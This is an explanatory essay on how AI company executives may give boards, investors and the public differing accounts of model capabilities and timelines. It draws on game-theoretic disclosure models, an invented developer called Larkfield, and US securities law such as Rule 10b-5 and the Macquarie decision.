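# Whether an AI company can tell investors and the public one story about its technology and its board another

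## Who knows what inside an AI company?

An AI company's executives brief its board of directors, pitch to investors, and publish product announcements and safety reports for everyone else. These accounts largely describe the same things, namely what the company's models can do (their capability) and when better ones will arrive (the timeline). The accounts can differ because executives choose what goes into each one, and they nearly always know more than their audience. Economists call this gap in knowledge information asymmetry.

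Some differences between what a company tells investors, the public and its board are ordinary business. A company that wants to keep a research method from its competitors has to keep it from the public too, and a board needs more detail than a customer does. Other differences amount to fraud, or to a breach of the duties that executives owe the board. Whether a difference is legitimate depends on who was told what, and on what the speaker knew at the time. Most of the leading Western developers are American, and US law deals with each audience separately. Securities law protects investors, corporate law governs what executives owe the board, and a few recent state statutes require developers to tell the public and regulators about serious risks.

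### What each party sees

Executives and research staff have the most direct access to evidence about a model. They follow its scores during training, run internal evaluations (tests of what the model can do and how it behaves) and often use it in their own work before any customer does. This produces a lot of material. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests the most capable AI models, assessed Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. According to METR's summary dated September 1, 2026 (METR, 2026), Anthropic supplied scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire about the model's capabilities, and an interview with a member of the team that tracks AI research and development. METR ran a few tests itself over ten business days, but only to complement Anthropic's material.

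Directors oversee the executives and can replace the chief executive. They see board papers, presentations and whatever else they think to ask for, most of which executives write. Some executives are also directors. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), chief executive Dario Amodei sits on the company's board and president Daniela Amodei chairs it, although a separate trust can elect a majority of the directors. Insiders on a board already know what management knows, so it is usually more useful to ask what the outside directors know.

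Investors differ in how much they know about a company. Those who buy into a private company typically see a slide deck and financial data, and can question management. Those who buy shares on a stock exchange rely on the prospectus, a disclosure document filed before a company first sells shares to the public, and later on quarterly and annual filings. Regulators may see a prospectus before these investors do. Anthropic confidentially submitted a draft to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator, on June 1, 2026, and filed publicly on October 26 (Anthropic 2026). For almost five months, SEC staff had a description of the company that ordinary investors could not read, which is lawful and common. Some shareholders also do business with the company. Alongside its public offering, Anthropic sold about $26 billion of non-voting shares to seven technology companies,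 including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia. A supplier or business partner may learn things through its work with the company that a small shareholder never will.

The public (here including customers, journalists, outside researchers and legislators) sees the least. It gets launch posts, the released product, and "system cards", which describe a new model's test results and safeguards. Some developers now also publish periodic safety reports. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has dozens of pages on how the company's models might cause catastrophic harm. It includes sections on how far it covers unreleased models and on the scope of redactions, and it refers to one system only as "Model 2". METR read a private version.

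### Why the gap is unusually wide in AI

Like any manufacturer, an AI developer knows more about its products than its customers do. It has a further advantage because it can use a model internally long before selling it, or without ever selling it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, by Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026), examines models that developers use for privileged tasks such as writing research code, generating training data and testing other models. Outsiders can examine a released model, but they depend on the company's reports for one used only internally. Charnock and colleagues point out that a developer could understate the risks if nobody outside can check. They think the incentive to mislead is weak, since a written report can later be used as evidence against the company that published it.

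AI companies already delay the release of finished models. OpenAI spent six months on safety research, risk assessment and further adjustment before it released GPT-4 in 2023. The delay matters more once the unreleased model helps to build the next one, because outsiders may then misjudge both what the company has and how fast it is progressing. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with researchers about what companies would do with models capable of AI research. Of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer, half expected companies to keep such models internal and 20% expected a public release. One participant described a middle course, in which a company uses a large unreleased model to train the cheaper models it offers customers. Others expected commercial pressure, leaks by insiders and the industry's habit of boasting to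 make capabilities public. Twenty opinions are weak evidence of what companies will do, but they show that people in the field consider a lasting gap between internal and public models plausible.

Events in 2026 gave outsiders some idea of the gap between AI companies' internal and public models. Anthropic published detailed benchmark results for Claude Mythos Preview before releasing it, including a large jump in cyberattack skills. Charnock and colleagues report that the company's staff had already used the model widely during the later stages of its development, and that Anthropic estimated their productivity had risen fourfold on average. In May, METR published the first risk assessment to compare internal models across companies, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable ones. By September, when METR's summary on Mythos 5.1 came out, Anthropic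 had 212 benchmark scores for the model that it had obtained before any customer used it. All three disclosures depended on the companies' cooperation, so outsiders would not have learned in this way about a strong internal model that nobody chose to mention.

Even people with full access to a model may not know what it can do, because capability is hard to measure. Developers rely on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored tasks. Once a model completes nearly all the tasks, the benchmark is "saturated" and can no longer distinguish a strong model from a stronger one. In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of an entry-level researcher. Because the model had saturated most of the relevant tests, the argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*.

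In the original version of its review, METR (2026) objected to the survey's small sample, coarse answer options and framing of the questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing response as negative. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, based on its own tests of the model and the absence of any public report, since the model's release, of it automating a key field of research. The lack of public reports would not have been available as evidence for a model still inside the company. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also reports that the capabilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure, based on evidence from models that anyone can use.

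This leaves directors in a weak position. METR's reviewers caught the miscounted survey response, but a director who read only a summary of the results could not have noticed it. Even with more access, a technical question can be hard to settle. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), specialists studied extensive non-public data on how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Much of the evidence that Anthropic kept out of the published version could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and researchers at both organizations remained significantly uncertain about how to combine it. Outside directors, who usually meet a few times a year and work from papers that management prepares, are unlikely to do better unless they hire their own experts. Most have to judge a technical claim by how much they trust the person making it.

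### Which developers have public shareholders

What a company must disclose, and to whom, depends partly on whether its shares trade on a stock exchange. As of early December 2026, most of the large American AI developers are publicly traded. Microsoft went public in 1986, Google in 2004, and Meta, then called Facebook, in 2012. Google's parent company, Alphabet, also owns the Google DeepMind laboratory.

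Two more AI companies went public in 2026. SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, raised $75 billion in its initial public offering soon after merging with his AI developer, xAI (Ruwitch, *SpaceX blasts off with a record-breaking $75 billion IPO*, 2026). Its shares began trading on June 12 (Ruwitch, *It's SpaceX's first day on the stock market*, 2026). Anthropic followed on the Nasdaq on November 19, selling shares at $83 each for gross proceeds of about $93.5 billion (Anthropic, 2026).

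OpenAI is still private, and its expected listing date has changed more than once. In August its chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told staff that the company would list in 2027, or sooner if growth held up, according to Dina's *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says* (2026). In September the company ruled out listing in 2026, a decision that The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026) attributed to prioritizing safety. President Greg Brockman repeated the 2027 date at a conference in November, according to Kitson's *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027* (2026). By December 1 the company expected to list in the first half of 2027 and was trying to raise up to $20 billion privately, after investors had shown less interest than it hoped in a larger round, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027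 as Fundraising Continues* (2026).

Listed companies must file regular public reports, but private companies like OpenAI ordinarily don't. OpenAI can therefore describe its technology to prospective investors in meetings and documents that the public never sees. It still cannot legally lie to them, because US rules against securities fraud also cover private share sales. But outsiders have far less to compare with its executives' public statements.

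The same fact about AI can also matter more at one listed developer than at another. Securities law depends largely on whether a fact is material, meaning important enough that a reasonable investor would weigh it in deciding whether to buy or sell. A disappointing training run could easily be material at Anthropic, which has little business apart from its models. The same result at Microsoft or SpaceX might be minor compared with the revenue from office software or rocket launches.

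### Four ways the accounts can diverge

Many mismatches are possible among four parties, but four types cover most of the cases that matter. The examples below use an invented developer, Larkfield.

| Type of divergence | Example |
|---|---|
| Investors hear more than the board believes | Larkfield's executives show investors a slide promising, by June, a model that can run a company's accounts unattended. The directors have just approved a budget that assumes two more years of work. |
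| The public hears less than the board knows | The directors have read test results in which an unreleased model broke into banking software. Executives publish a launch post about a weaker model's modest hacking skills and leave out the stronger model. |
| The board hears less than executives know | The head of research tells the chief executive that the main training run has failed and must start again. The chief executive's next board paper still lists it as on schedule. |
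| Everyone hears the same forecast, with different confidence | The chief executive names 2028 to every audience as the year Larkfield will automate its own research. Directors hear that the odds are one in three, investors hear "we expect", and a journalist hears "it could happen". |

Directors may disagree with one another, so anyone claiming that a company told investors more than its board believed has to show what the directors thought, using minutes, papers or testimony. The same difficulty applies to what executives know. If an engineer saw a bad result that never reached the chief executive, the chief executive's optimistic paper to the board would be wrong but not dishonest.

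Companies often have an acceptable reason for telling the public less than the board knows, and sometimes they admit to the omission. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from METR's October assessment, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was withholding confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe in general terms what was missing. Readers of that document therefore know that something was withheld, unlike Larkfield's customers in the example above.

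A difference in confidence is the hardest of the four to spot, because no one has to be told anything false. Something close to it happened with Anthropic's August report. Anthropic said in the public version that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a commentary on METR's findings, describes a more doubtful private version. Its central estimate was just under two, and Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". Using figures from the private version, METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

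The two versions do not contradict each other, and an outside evaluator read the private one. Nothing in the episode indicates that Anthropic's directors heard a different story from the public. But the missing doubt was relevant to a decision. Anthropic had set an early-warning threshold for the automation of AI research. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

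## Why would executives tell different audiences different things?

Investors use what executives tell them to decide whether to put in money and at what price, directors to decide whether to step in, and rival companies to decide what to work on next. Executives have a stake in all of these decisions, and they may want investors to believe one thing and the board another. Economists have studied since the early 1980s when listeners can trust a speaker who has a stake in what they decide. Most research on company disclosure covers whether a company reveals something, what it reveals and how. Jorgensen, Li and Melumad (2022) point out in *Selective Disclosure, Expertise Acquisition and Price Informativeness* that researchers have neglected whom the company tells.

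### One public statement or two private ones

*Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) presents a simplified version of the problem. A speaker knows which of two situations is real. Two listeners do not, and each must choose between two actions. The speaker's claims are "cheap talk", meaning that they take no money or effort to make, do not bind the speaker, and cannot be checked. The listeners understand the speaker's interests, so they believe a claim only if the speaker would have no reason to make it falsely.

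In this example, the executives of Larkfield, the invented AI developer from the previous section, know whether a breakthrough is near or far off. If investors believe it is near, the executives gain 10 if the investors are right, but only 3 if they are wrong, because disappointment follows. If the board believes it is near, the board intervenes, perhaps by ordering more safety tests or by taking the launch decision away from the executives. The executives then lose 6, whether or not the board is right. They neither gain nor lose from an audience that believes the breakthrough is far off. Only the relative sizes of these numbers matter.

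| Executives' gain or loss if... | Breakthrough is near | Breakthrough is far |
|---|---|---|
| investors believe "near" | +10 | +3 |
| the board believes "near" | −6 | −6 |
| both believe "near" | +4 | −3 |
| both believe "far" | 0 | 0 |

Suppose first that the executives have to make a single statement that both audiences hear. When the breakthrough is near, announcing it brings them 10 − 6 = 4, compared with 0 for denying it. When it is far off, a false announcement would bring them 3 − 6 = −3, so they do better to admit that it is far off. Investors and directors can work out that the executives do better by being honest in both situations, so they can believe the statement.

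If the executives can now speak to each audience privately, they will always tell investors "near", because that gains them 10 or 3 rather than 0. They will always tell the board "far", because saying "near" would always lose them 6. Neither message depends on the truth any longer, so neither contains any information. Investors and directors who understand this will ignore what they hear and keep their earlier beliefs.

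In one of Farrell and Gibbons's examples, a company wants a high rating for its bonds and low wage demands from its union. In private, it would always tell the rating agency that profits are strong and the union that they are weak, so neither should believe it. But both may be able to believe what it announces to everyone. Farrell and Gibbons call this "mutual discipline".

Whether a public statement can be honest depends on what the speaker gains or loses with each audience by telling the truth instead of lying. It can be honest if the sum for the two audiences is not negative in any situation. When Larkfield's breakthrough is near, telling the truth gains the speaker 10 with investors and loses 6 with the board, a total of 4. When it is far, telling the truth loses 3 with investors and gains 6 with the board, a total of 3. A speaker who has reason to be honest with each audience separately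 will therefore be honest with both together. The reverse is not always true. Larkfield's speaker can be honest in public, but in private would gain by lying to investors when the breakthrough is far and to the board when it is near.

The result depends on the numbers. If the board's intervention reduced the executives' payoff by only 2, they would announce "near" regardless of the truth, because even the false announcement would bring 3 − 2 = 1. If it reduced their payoff by 12, they would never admit to a breakthrough, because 10 − 12 = −2. And if the board rewarded good news instead of intervening, the executives would want both audiences to believe "near" and would have no reason to avoid a false announcement. Speaking in public helps only when the speaker would gain from one audience believing a claim and lose from another believing it. It does little to prevent hype that investors,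 directors and customers would all like to hear.

Executives are sometimes more honest in private than in public. Suppose Larkfield's investors punish disappointment so severely that misleading them lowers the executives' payoff by 3 instead of raising it by 3. The executives would then tell investors the truth in a private meeting. But if the board's intervention lowers their payoff by 12, they will not say "near" anywhere the directors can hear it, so investors learn nothing from a public statement. Farrell and Gibbons call this "subversion" and compare it to a letter of recommendation, whose writer may be less frank if the subject is going to read it. So confidential briefings to investors are, by themselves, weak evidence that a company is deceiving anyone.

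Executives may also prefer to say nothing definite. If investors already lean toward "near" and the directors toward "far", Larkfield's executives can stay vague, collect 10 or 3, and avoid intervention. An honest public statement would bring them only 4 or 0. The paper's example is a boss with two candidates for one promotion, each of whom will stay as long as there is a reasonable chance of getting it. The boss wants to keep both, so the boss tells them nothing. A company in this position has a motive to say nothing in public, even though it could speak credibly.

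### What the model assumes

The model leaves out most of what keeps real executives honest. Its speakers have no reputation to protect and face no penalty for lying, and its listeners cannot verify anything. Larkfield's executives would be honest in private if the penalty were more than 3 for misleading investors and more than 6 for misleading the board. If only one lie in ten came to light, the penalties would have to be ten times as large, so the chance of detection matters as much as the size of the penalty.

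The two audiences also have to be separate. At a real company, directors can ask for the slides investors saw. If Larkfield's board reads every investor presentation, and the investors know it does, the executives are again making one statement to both. This safeguard takes little effort, but it fails if executives make the important claims out loud in meetings.

The model also assumes that the executives know the truth and that it takes one of only two forms. AI timelines fit neither assumption, because the next level of capability could be months, years or decades away, and the people building it are often unsure which. In *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences*, McLean (2008) extended the model to three situations and found cases where the speaker can inform the audiences in private but can say nothing credible in public. The two-situation model therefore makes public statements look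 somewhat better than they are.

Battaglini and Makarov tested the theory in *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences* by having people play games of this kind in a laboratory. Speakers shared more information in the games where the theory allows for honesty, and adding a second audience changed what they told the first. A laboratory game is very different from a funding round, but the results are some evidence that people adjust what they say to who else is listening.

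### Why a chief executive might keep things from the board

The Larkfield example takes it as given that the executives lose 6 when the board intervenes. Adams and Ferreira (2007), in *A Theory of Friendly Boards*, explain where such a cost might come from and how it affects what directors hear. An American board both advises and monitors the chief executive. In the model, monitoring means that the board can impose a different choice of project. The chief executive wants the board's advice but does not want to be overruled. Directors do both jobs better when they are well informed, and they depend on the chief executive for much of their information.

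The model runs in three steps. First, the chief executive learns which set of projects is worth considering and decides whether to tell the board. Next, the board investigates and chooses how closely to monitor. It can find the best project only if it knows which set to consider. Finally, either the board takes over the decision, or the chief executive makes it with whatever advice the board has offered. The chief executive prefers a somewhat different project from the one shareholders would choose, and also values being in charge for its own sake.

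Two things make a board monitor more closely. One is independence, because directors whose careers do not depend on the chief executive find it easier to resist. The other is information, because a board that knows what the options are has more to gain from taking over. By informing the board, the chief executive therefore raises the chance of losing control. It is worth doing only if

gain from better advice ≥ rise in the chance of losing control × net cost of losing control.

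A chief executive who is going to lose the decision would still rather lose it to directors who understand it, so the loss from losing control is counted net of that benefit. In an example with invented numbers, better advice is worth 4 to the chief executive and losing control is a net loss of 20. With a friendly board, sharing the information raises the chance of losing control by 10 percentage points, an expected loss of 2, so the chief executive shares it. With a more independent board, the chance rises by 30 points, an expected loss of 6, so the chief executive keeps quiet. Adams and Ferreira prove that the chief executive tells the board everything up to a certain level of independence and nothing beyond it.

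Shareholders who anticipate this may choose a friendlier board than they would otherwise want. They do not need to when the chief executive cares so little about control that he or she will inform even a fully independent board. In other cases, shareholders would have to give up too much board independence to get the information, and they do better with an independent board that monitors without it. But monitoring without the information is never best when the chief executive is almost the only source of the facts. Outside directors of an AI company are nearly that dependent on the chief executive for technical facts. On this model, their shareholders have more reason than most to want a board that the chief executive will talk to.

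That conclusion needs some caution, because the information withheld in the model is about which project suits the company best. A board meant to guard against serious harm needs bad news most when the chief executive least wants it to act, and a friendly board that hears everything but seldom intervenes would offer little protection. The model also assumes that directors cannot penalize a chief executive for staying silent. Adams and Ferreira justify this by saying that directors with limited time may not know what to ask for. That is realistic, but a legal duty to volunteer important information would weaken the trade-off.

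Changing the board's structure can also weaken a chief executive's incentive to withhold information. Several European countries, including Germany, have a two-tier system in which a supervisory board does the monitoring. The chief executive can then consult advisers without giving the same information to the people who might intervene. Adams and Ferreira suggest that an audit committee can play part of this supervisory role within a single board.

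Nobody has a good way to measure what chief executives leave out of their board papers, as Adams and Ferreira more or less concede. Comparing companies with friendly and independent boards does not show how the type of board affects what executives disclose, because companies do not get their boards at random. A survey of the field by Adams, Hermalin and Weisbach suggests reading many studies of boards as joint evidence about how directors are selected and what they then do. Executives could plausibly withhold information because they fear the board will interfere. OpenAI's directors alleged a lack of candor when they dismissed chief executive Sam Altman in November 2023, but the allegation does not show that fear of interference was the reason.

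### Why silence should count as bad news

In the models so far, speakers say whatever suits them. In another group of models, speakers may leave things out but never lie, because someone can check their claims afterward.

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, used the example of someone selling boxes of apples. Each box holds between 0 and 100 apples, the seller knows how many, and buyers can count them after the sale. If a label reads "at least six", a buyer should conclude that the box holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven" and charged more. By the same reasoning, a buyer should conclude that a box with no label is empty. Since buyers assume the worst that the label allows, the seller does best by stating the exact number.

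*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) reached the same result for a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and can conceal but not falsify them. The buyer responds with "extreme skepticism", so the salesman discloses everything that matters. By this reasoning, if an AI developer publishes no score on a well-known test, readers should assume that its model did badly.

Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only a few facts. The salesman reports the most favorable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst of those. If a developer had 212 benchmark scores, as Anthropic did for Claude Mythos 5.1, and its launch post showed only ten, customers should assume that the other 202 were no more impressive than the weakest of the ten. They would learn something from the post, but much less than an evaluator who saw all 212.

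An audience can interpret a company's silence correctly only if it knows what the company wants it to believe. If a developer says nothing about a model's hacking skills, an investor who thinks the company wants to impress will conclude that the model is weak, while a legislator who thinks the company wants to avoid regulation will conclude that the model is dangerous. They cannot both be right about why the company stayed silent, and neither may know which motive was stronger.

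### Why audiences give silence the benefit of the doubt

In practice, companies keep quiet about a great deal, and their audiences don't always assume the worst. One explanation is that disclosure can be costly. Zhu's *Verrecchia (1983)* summarizes a 1983 model by Robert Verrecchia in which a manager discloses news above a certain threshold and withholds anything below it. In the apple example, suppose every number from 0 to 100 is equally likely, and revealing the number costs the seller the value of 10 apples. Sellers with fewer than 20 now stay silent. Their boxes hold 10 apples on average, so buyers pay them for 10, which is less than the overall average of 50 but more than they would pay for an empty box. A seller with 19 who revealed the number would be left with the value of only 9 apples, compared with 10 for staying silent.

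For an AI developer, the main drawback of disclosure is usually that competitors can learn from it. Zhu notes that this drawback could shrink over time and that the threshold for disclosure would fall with it, which may help explain why companies report some results late. A training method that a developer keeps secret this year may be common knowledge next year, and the developer then loses nothing by describing it.

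Costs cannot be the whole explanation, because managers also withhold facts that would be of no use to a competitor. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, gives annual earnings forecasts as an example. Withholding can work partly because the audience isn't sure the manager has the information. In the apple example, suppose disclosure is free again, but half of all sellers have never counted their apples and cannot prove that they haven't. A seller who has counted and found a low number can now hide among those who have not. Sellers who have counted fewer than about 41 apples stay silent, and buyers pay silent sellers for about 41. If buyers believed that nine sellers in ten had counted, the cut-off would fall to about 24.

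This second problem is probably worse for AI. Outsiders seldom know which tests a developer has run on an unreleased model, and since many benchmarks are saturated, a developer may honestly lack a good measurement. Outsiders therefore can't distinguish a company that found something alarming from one that never checked. It would help to know what each developer had measured, even before seeing the results. *AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) calls for standardized AI disclosures, mainly so that insurers, auditors, buyers and investors can price the risks of AI. A standard list would also make gaps visible. If nine developers reported a result and a tenth left the line blank, the tenth could not easily pass as a company with nothing to report.

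### Honest reasons for telling one audience less

Larkfield's executives would have no innocent reason to knowingly tell investors that the technology is "near" and the board that it is "far". But there are several common and legitimate reasons to tell one audience less than another, so silence alone is little evidence of deception.

The most familiar reason is to protect trade secrets. Dye (1986), in *Proprietary and Nonproprietary Disclosures*, offers a theory of why managers disclose selectively even when they could prove everything they said. The paper defines proprietary information as anything whose disclosure could change the company's future earnings, not counting what it pays its senior managers. A new training method clearly qualifies. The fact that the method works might too, since rivals would then know where to look. Directors have to keep such things confidential, and investors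 in a private company can sign an agreement to do so, but the public can't. Executives can easily abuse this reason, because shareholders can't check whether a fact is commercially sensitive without seeing it. It is more convincing when a company says what kind of thing it is withholding, as Anthropic did when it redacted METR's October assessment.

Executives may also withhold information for security reasons, even inside the company. Larkfield, for example, has an unreleased model that broke into banking software. Publishing the method would help criminals until the banks had fixed the flaw. The directors need to know that the model can do this, how well the company has secured it and what the company plans to do next. They do not need the working attack code, and every extra copy of it is a risk. Security is therefore a strong reason to keep the method from the public, a weaker reason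 to hide from them that the model has such skills, and no reason to hide that from the board.

Accounts can also differ because the people giving them disagree. Suppose Larkfield's head of research expects the breakthrough in two years and its head of engineering expects it in five. If one briefs investors and the other briefs the board, the two audiences hear different timelines even though nobody has lied. Such disagreement is plausible at a real developer, since Anthropic's researchers were unsure how much AI was speeding up their work. But a chief executive who knows about the disagreement can exploit it by sending the optimist to every investor meeting and the pessimist to every board meeting, so that the company tells two stories through sincere speakers. Giving both audiences the full range of staff opinion would avoid this.

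Audiences need different amounts of detail. An investor may want to know what a training run will cost and when it will bring in revenue, while a director deciding whether to approve it also needs to know how it could fail. Technical detail takes a long time to explain to people without the background. Grossman gives the example of a doctor who has contributed to research on ulcers. A listener might need four years of medical school to understand the contribution, so the doctor is tempted to say "I am the best ulcer doctor in the world," which is easy to understand and almost impossible to check. AI companies face the same temptation to reduce hundreds of test results to a claim that their model is the most capable yet.

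A long, difficult document isn't necessarily evasive, either. *Strategic complexity in disclosure* presents a model in which markets may react more favorably to complex releases than to simple ones, although companies are usually suspected of complicating bad news so that fewer people will notice it. An AI company that gives its board a hundred technical pages and the public one page may therefore have good reasons for both, provided that the one page fairly summarizes the hundred.

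## What does US securities law forbid a company to say about its technology?

US securities law punishes some lies to investors, unlike Farrell and Gibbons's model, in which speakers can lie without being punished. It also requires companies to publish certain facts they might prefer to keep quiet. But it has never required a company to tell investors everything its directors know. A listed AI developer can sometimes keep a failed training run secret for months, even if the news would move its share price.

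Most suits over misleading statements rely on Rule 10b-5, which the SEC adopted in 1942. The rule forbids false statements of material fact. It also forbids leaving out a material fact when the omission makes the speaker's other statements misleading. The SEC can enforce the rule, and so can investors, because courts have inferred a right to sue that the rule's text doesn't mention.

### What investors have to prove

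Suppose Larkfield is now a listed company. In March its board papers give a 30% chance that the next model will be six months late. In April the chief executive tells an investor conference that the model is "on track". In July the company announces the delay, the shares fall nearly 8%, and people who bought in May sue.

| What the investors must prove | How the board papers might help |
|---|---|
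| The statement was false or misleading | They record what the company knew in April |
| The omitted fact was material | They give the company's own estimate of the risk |
| The speaker had scienter (intent to deceive, or recklessness) | They may show that the chief executive had seen the estimate |
| The statement was connected with a purchase or sale of shares | Little |
| The investors relied on the statement, directly or through the share price | Little |
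| They lost money because the truth came out | They may show that the delay announced in July was the one the directors had discussed |

The papers do not by themselves prove that "on track" was false. A 30% chance of delay leaves a 70% chance of finishing on time, and a chief executive might honestly call that on track. The investors would have a better case if the papers showed that the schedule had already slipped, or that management had told the directors to plan for a later date. Papers written in May would help them less, since they might only record what the company learned after the speech.

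Whether investors can prove scienter depends partly on who read what. In *Ernst & Ernst v. Hochfelder* (1976), the Supreme Court required more than carelessness. The appeals courts have since accepted recklessness, which roughly means that the danger of misleading people was so obvious that the speaker must have been aware of it. If Larkfield's chief executive presented the 30% estimate to the board in person, the investors have strong evidence of knowledge. If the head of research wrote the estimate and it never reached the chief executive, it may help to show that the statement was misleading, but it is weak evidence of intent. Courts differ on when investors can combine what several employees knew and attribute it to the company.

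Investors rarely have the board papers when they sue. Under the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995, their complaint must contain facts that support a "strong inference" of scienter. In *Tellabs v. Makor* (2007), the Supreme Court said this inference must be at least as convincing as any innocent explanation. Investors normally cannot demand internal documents until a judge allows the case to proceed, so they depend on former employees, leaks and documents from other cases.

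A suit against the chipmaker Nvidia tested whether investors can pursue a case without the company's internal documents. The investors alleged that Nvidia and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, had understated how much revenue came from cryptocurrency miners, which the company denied. They relied on former employees' descriptions of internal sales data and on an outside expert's estimates. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, let the case continue in 2023. The Supreme Court agreed to review that decision, then dismissed the appeal in December 2024 without ruling on it.

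The SEC has an easier task than investors who sue. It can demand documents during an investigation, and it doesn't have to show that anybody relied on a statement or lost money. Under a separate statute, it can also bring some cases over the sale of securities by showing only negligence.

### Private companies and public announcements

Rule 10b-5 also protects people who buy shares in a private company. It covers fraud "in connection with the purchase or sale of any security" (FindLaw, *Employment of manipulative and deceptive devices*), and the statute behind it expressly includes securities not listed on an exchange. In 2018 the SEC used the rule against Theranos, a blood-testing company that never went public. The rule applies to a slide that OpenAI shows investors in a funding round, as it does to a speech by Microsoft's chief executive.

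Investors in private companies may find it harder to prove that they relied on a company's claim. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court let buyers of widely traded shares presume that the market price reflects what a company has said publicly. Someone who buys a private company's shares normally has to show that they heard the claim and relied on it. The purchase contract may also state that the buyer relied on nothing outside the written agreement, and courts often hold professional investors to that clause.

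Securities law can apply to statements in launch posts, interviews and technical reports, even when they are not addressed to investors, if investors could be expected to act on them. A chief executive who misleads only the directors, however, has usually not deceived anyone who is buying or selling shares, and the directors' remedies come mainly from state corporate law.

### Silence and half-truths

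Companies that simply say nothing about bad news usually have not broken Rule 10b-5. The leading authority is the Supreme Court's *Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L.P.* (2024). Macquarie owned terminals that stored several products, including a fuel oil containing about 3% sulfur. In 2016 a United Nations agency capped sulfur in shipping fuel at 0.5%, starting in 2020. Macquarie did not discuss the cap in its offering documents. In February 2018 it announced that customers had contracted for less storage, partly because the market for this oil was shrinking, and its shares fell by about 41%.

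An SEC regulation called Item 303 requires listed companies to describe "known trends or uncertainties" that are reasonably likely to have a material effect on their revenue or income. Moab, an investor, argued that Macquarie had violated Item 303 and that this was enough for a fraud claim. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. Rule 10b-5 covers an omission only if it makes "statements made" misleading, so investors must first identify a statement that the omission made misleading. Justice Sotomayor's opinion gives the example of a child who eats a whole cake. The child tells a half-truth by admitting only to having had dessert, but not by staying silent.

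Moab and the US government answered that investors know Item 303 requires companies to report all known trends, so when a report mentions none, they conclude that there are none. In Grossman's apple example, buyers treat silence as bad news because labels are voluntary. Moab argued that when disclosure is compulsory, investors treat silence as good news, so a company that omits a known trend misleads them. This is persuasive as economics, but the Court rejected it because it would make the words "statements made" superfluous and turn a rule against fraud into a rule about disclosure.

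The SEC can still punish a company for violating Item 303, and investors can still sue if the violation turns another statement in a report into a half-truth. The Supreme Court expressly declined to say when a statement is misleading enough to count as a half-truth. It also left open whether the two parts of Rule 10b-5 that cover fraudulent schemes and practices apply to pure omissions.

Under these rules, Larkfield could release a modest model and say nothing about the stronger one it was using internally. It could truthfully call the modest model "the most capable we offer", but not "the most capable we have built". The claim "Every training run has made our models better" would become untrue, or at best a half-truth, as soon as a run failed. Executives who want to keep unreleased work secret without misleading anyone need to be careful with words like "every", "best" and "latest".

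Other rules do require companies to disclose information, but mostly on a schedule. If a delay to Larkfield's next model were reasonably likely to hurt revenue materially, Item 303 would require the company to describe it in its next periodic report. Between reports, a listed company must announce certain events within a few days, such as a major acquisition or the departure of its chief executive, but a failed training run is not on the list. Stock exchange rules are broader. Nasdaq, where Anthropic is listed, tells companies to disclose material information promptly, but it allows delay for good business reasons, and investors generally cannot sue over a breach.

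### When is a doubt important enough to matter?

A false statement or half-truth violates Rule 10b-5 only if it concerns a material fact. In *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), a case about shareholder voting, the Supreme Court held that a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important. An omitted fact meets this standard if there is a substantial likelihood that it would have significantly altered the "total mix" of available information.

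That test is hard to apply to something that may never happen. In *Basic v. Levinson*, a company had publicly denied being in merger talks while it was holding them. The company argued that talks were immaterial until the parties had agreed on the price and structure of a deal. The Supreme Court rejected that rule. It applied the *TSC* test to Rule 10b-5 and said that the materiality of an uncertain event depends on balancing how probable the event is against how much it would matter to the company.

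Larkfield's delay is also an uncertain event. Suppose the company would be worth $1 trillion if the model arrived on time and 8% less if it were late. With a 30% chance of delay, the expected loss is

0.30 × 8% = 2.4%, or $24 billion.

The investors would say that any buyer would want to know about a risk of that size. The company would reply that its shares move by 2.4% in an ordinary week. It might add that accountants often treat errors below 5% as immaterial, although SEC staff guidance from 1999 allows this only as a starting point. No court has set a cut-off, and the Supreme Court called for judgment, so the calculation only helps organize the argument.

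It also matters what investors already believed. AI launches often slip, and sensible buyers may have allowed for that before the chief executive spoke.

| Chance of delay that investors had assumed | Further loss of value if they learned it was 30% |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.4%, or $24 billion |
| 5% | 2.0%, or $20 billion |
| 25% | 0.4%, or $4 billion |

Saying "on track" makes the omission more serious because it moves investors toward the top of the table. If the company had repeatedly warned that its dates were rough guesses, investors would be nearer the bottom, and the same 30% estimate would be less likely to count as material.

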